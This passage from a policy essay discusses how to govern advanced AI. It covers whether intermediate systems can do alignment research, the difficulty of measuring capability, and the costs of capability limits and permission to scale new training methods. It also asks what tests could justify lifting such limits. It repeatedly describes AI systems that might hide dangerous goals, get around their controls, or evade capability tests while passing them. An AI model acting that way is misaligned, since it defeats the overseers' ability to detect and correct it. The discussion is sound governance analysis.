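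Barnett and Gillen doubt that such a system could do enough. They count useful alignment research as a hard task, so they think an AI that could greatly accelerate it would already be dangerous. They seem right to suspect that disagreements about using AI to monitor AI are usually about how capable the system doing the work has to be. The agents that reduced ten well-defined failures in small models show that some alignment research is possible below the dangerous level of capability, but not that all the necessary research is.

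The plan also depends on knowing where the intermediate level ends. If dangerous goals appear only at high ability, the intermediate systems will behave well because they are safe, and their success may encourage the company to build a more capable system that is dangerous.

It is difficult even to tell how capable a system is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Barnett and Gillen ask developers to shut down any AI that could get around its controls. They include any AI that could get around the tests of its abilities, because nobody would then know whether the controls still worked.

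### Limits that don't wait for proof

A law that lets governments act once they have proof of dangerous goals could work if people notice those goals early. If they notice late, the proof may come from a system that nobody can stop. Limits for this case have to depend on things people can observe earlier, such as what a system can do or how a company trained it. The SAFE AI Act's proposed bounds on capability growth are an example.

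Companies have already limited themselves in both ways. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't need to establish Astra's goals to do this. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety, which limits the training method.

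Governments would probably need to limit both how able AI systems can be and how far developers can scale up new training methods without permission. A limit on ability applies to a system whether or not it is hiding something, but a new training method might take an AI from harmless to far above the limit in one step. Requiring permission to scale up new methods would help with that, but not with a familiar method that starts to produce dangerous goals at a higher level of ability.

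Either kind of limit will restrict some harmless systems. If one in twenty systems above the limit would have had dangerous goals, governments would block nineteen harmless systems for every dangerous one. If one of the nineteen would have discovered a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 200,000 more deaths.

Critics also think the limits could make society less safe. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few developers concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer to strengthen defences that would help whether or not the worst fears about AI are right. This is a strong objection to a permanent system of a few approved companies, but a weaker one to a limit that applies equally to everyone.

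Another objection is that the argument for precaution can justify almost anything. Suppose a limit costs the world $1 trillion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10,000 trillion. The limit is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by just 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so supporters could defend the limit whatever the evidence.

The objection is weaker if the chance of catastrophe is several per cent. METR's doubts about detection mean that good test results can't show that the chance is lower, but those doubts don't show that it is high either. The estimate then depends largely on the arguments about whether capable AI will have long-term goals at all.

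Companies can reasonably ask what would get a limit lifted. If a system that hides its goals would pass the same tests as a harmless one, passing those tests can't be enough, but a limit that can't be lifted any other way is effectively a ban. Governments could instead require a detection tool that reliably finds goals planted by outside researchers in models of similar ability, along with controls that withstand independent testing. Cotra thinks people still lack the shared knowledge needed even to discuss such standards properly. Requiring companies to publish more of their evidence would help build that knowledge, and would burden them far less than stopping their work.
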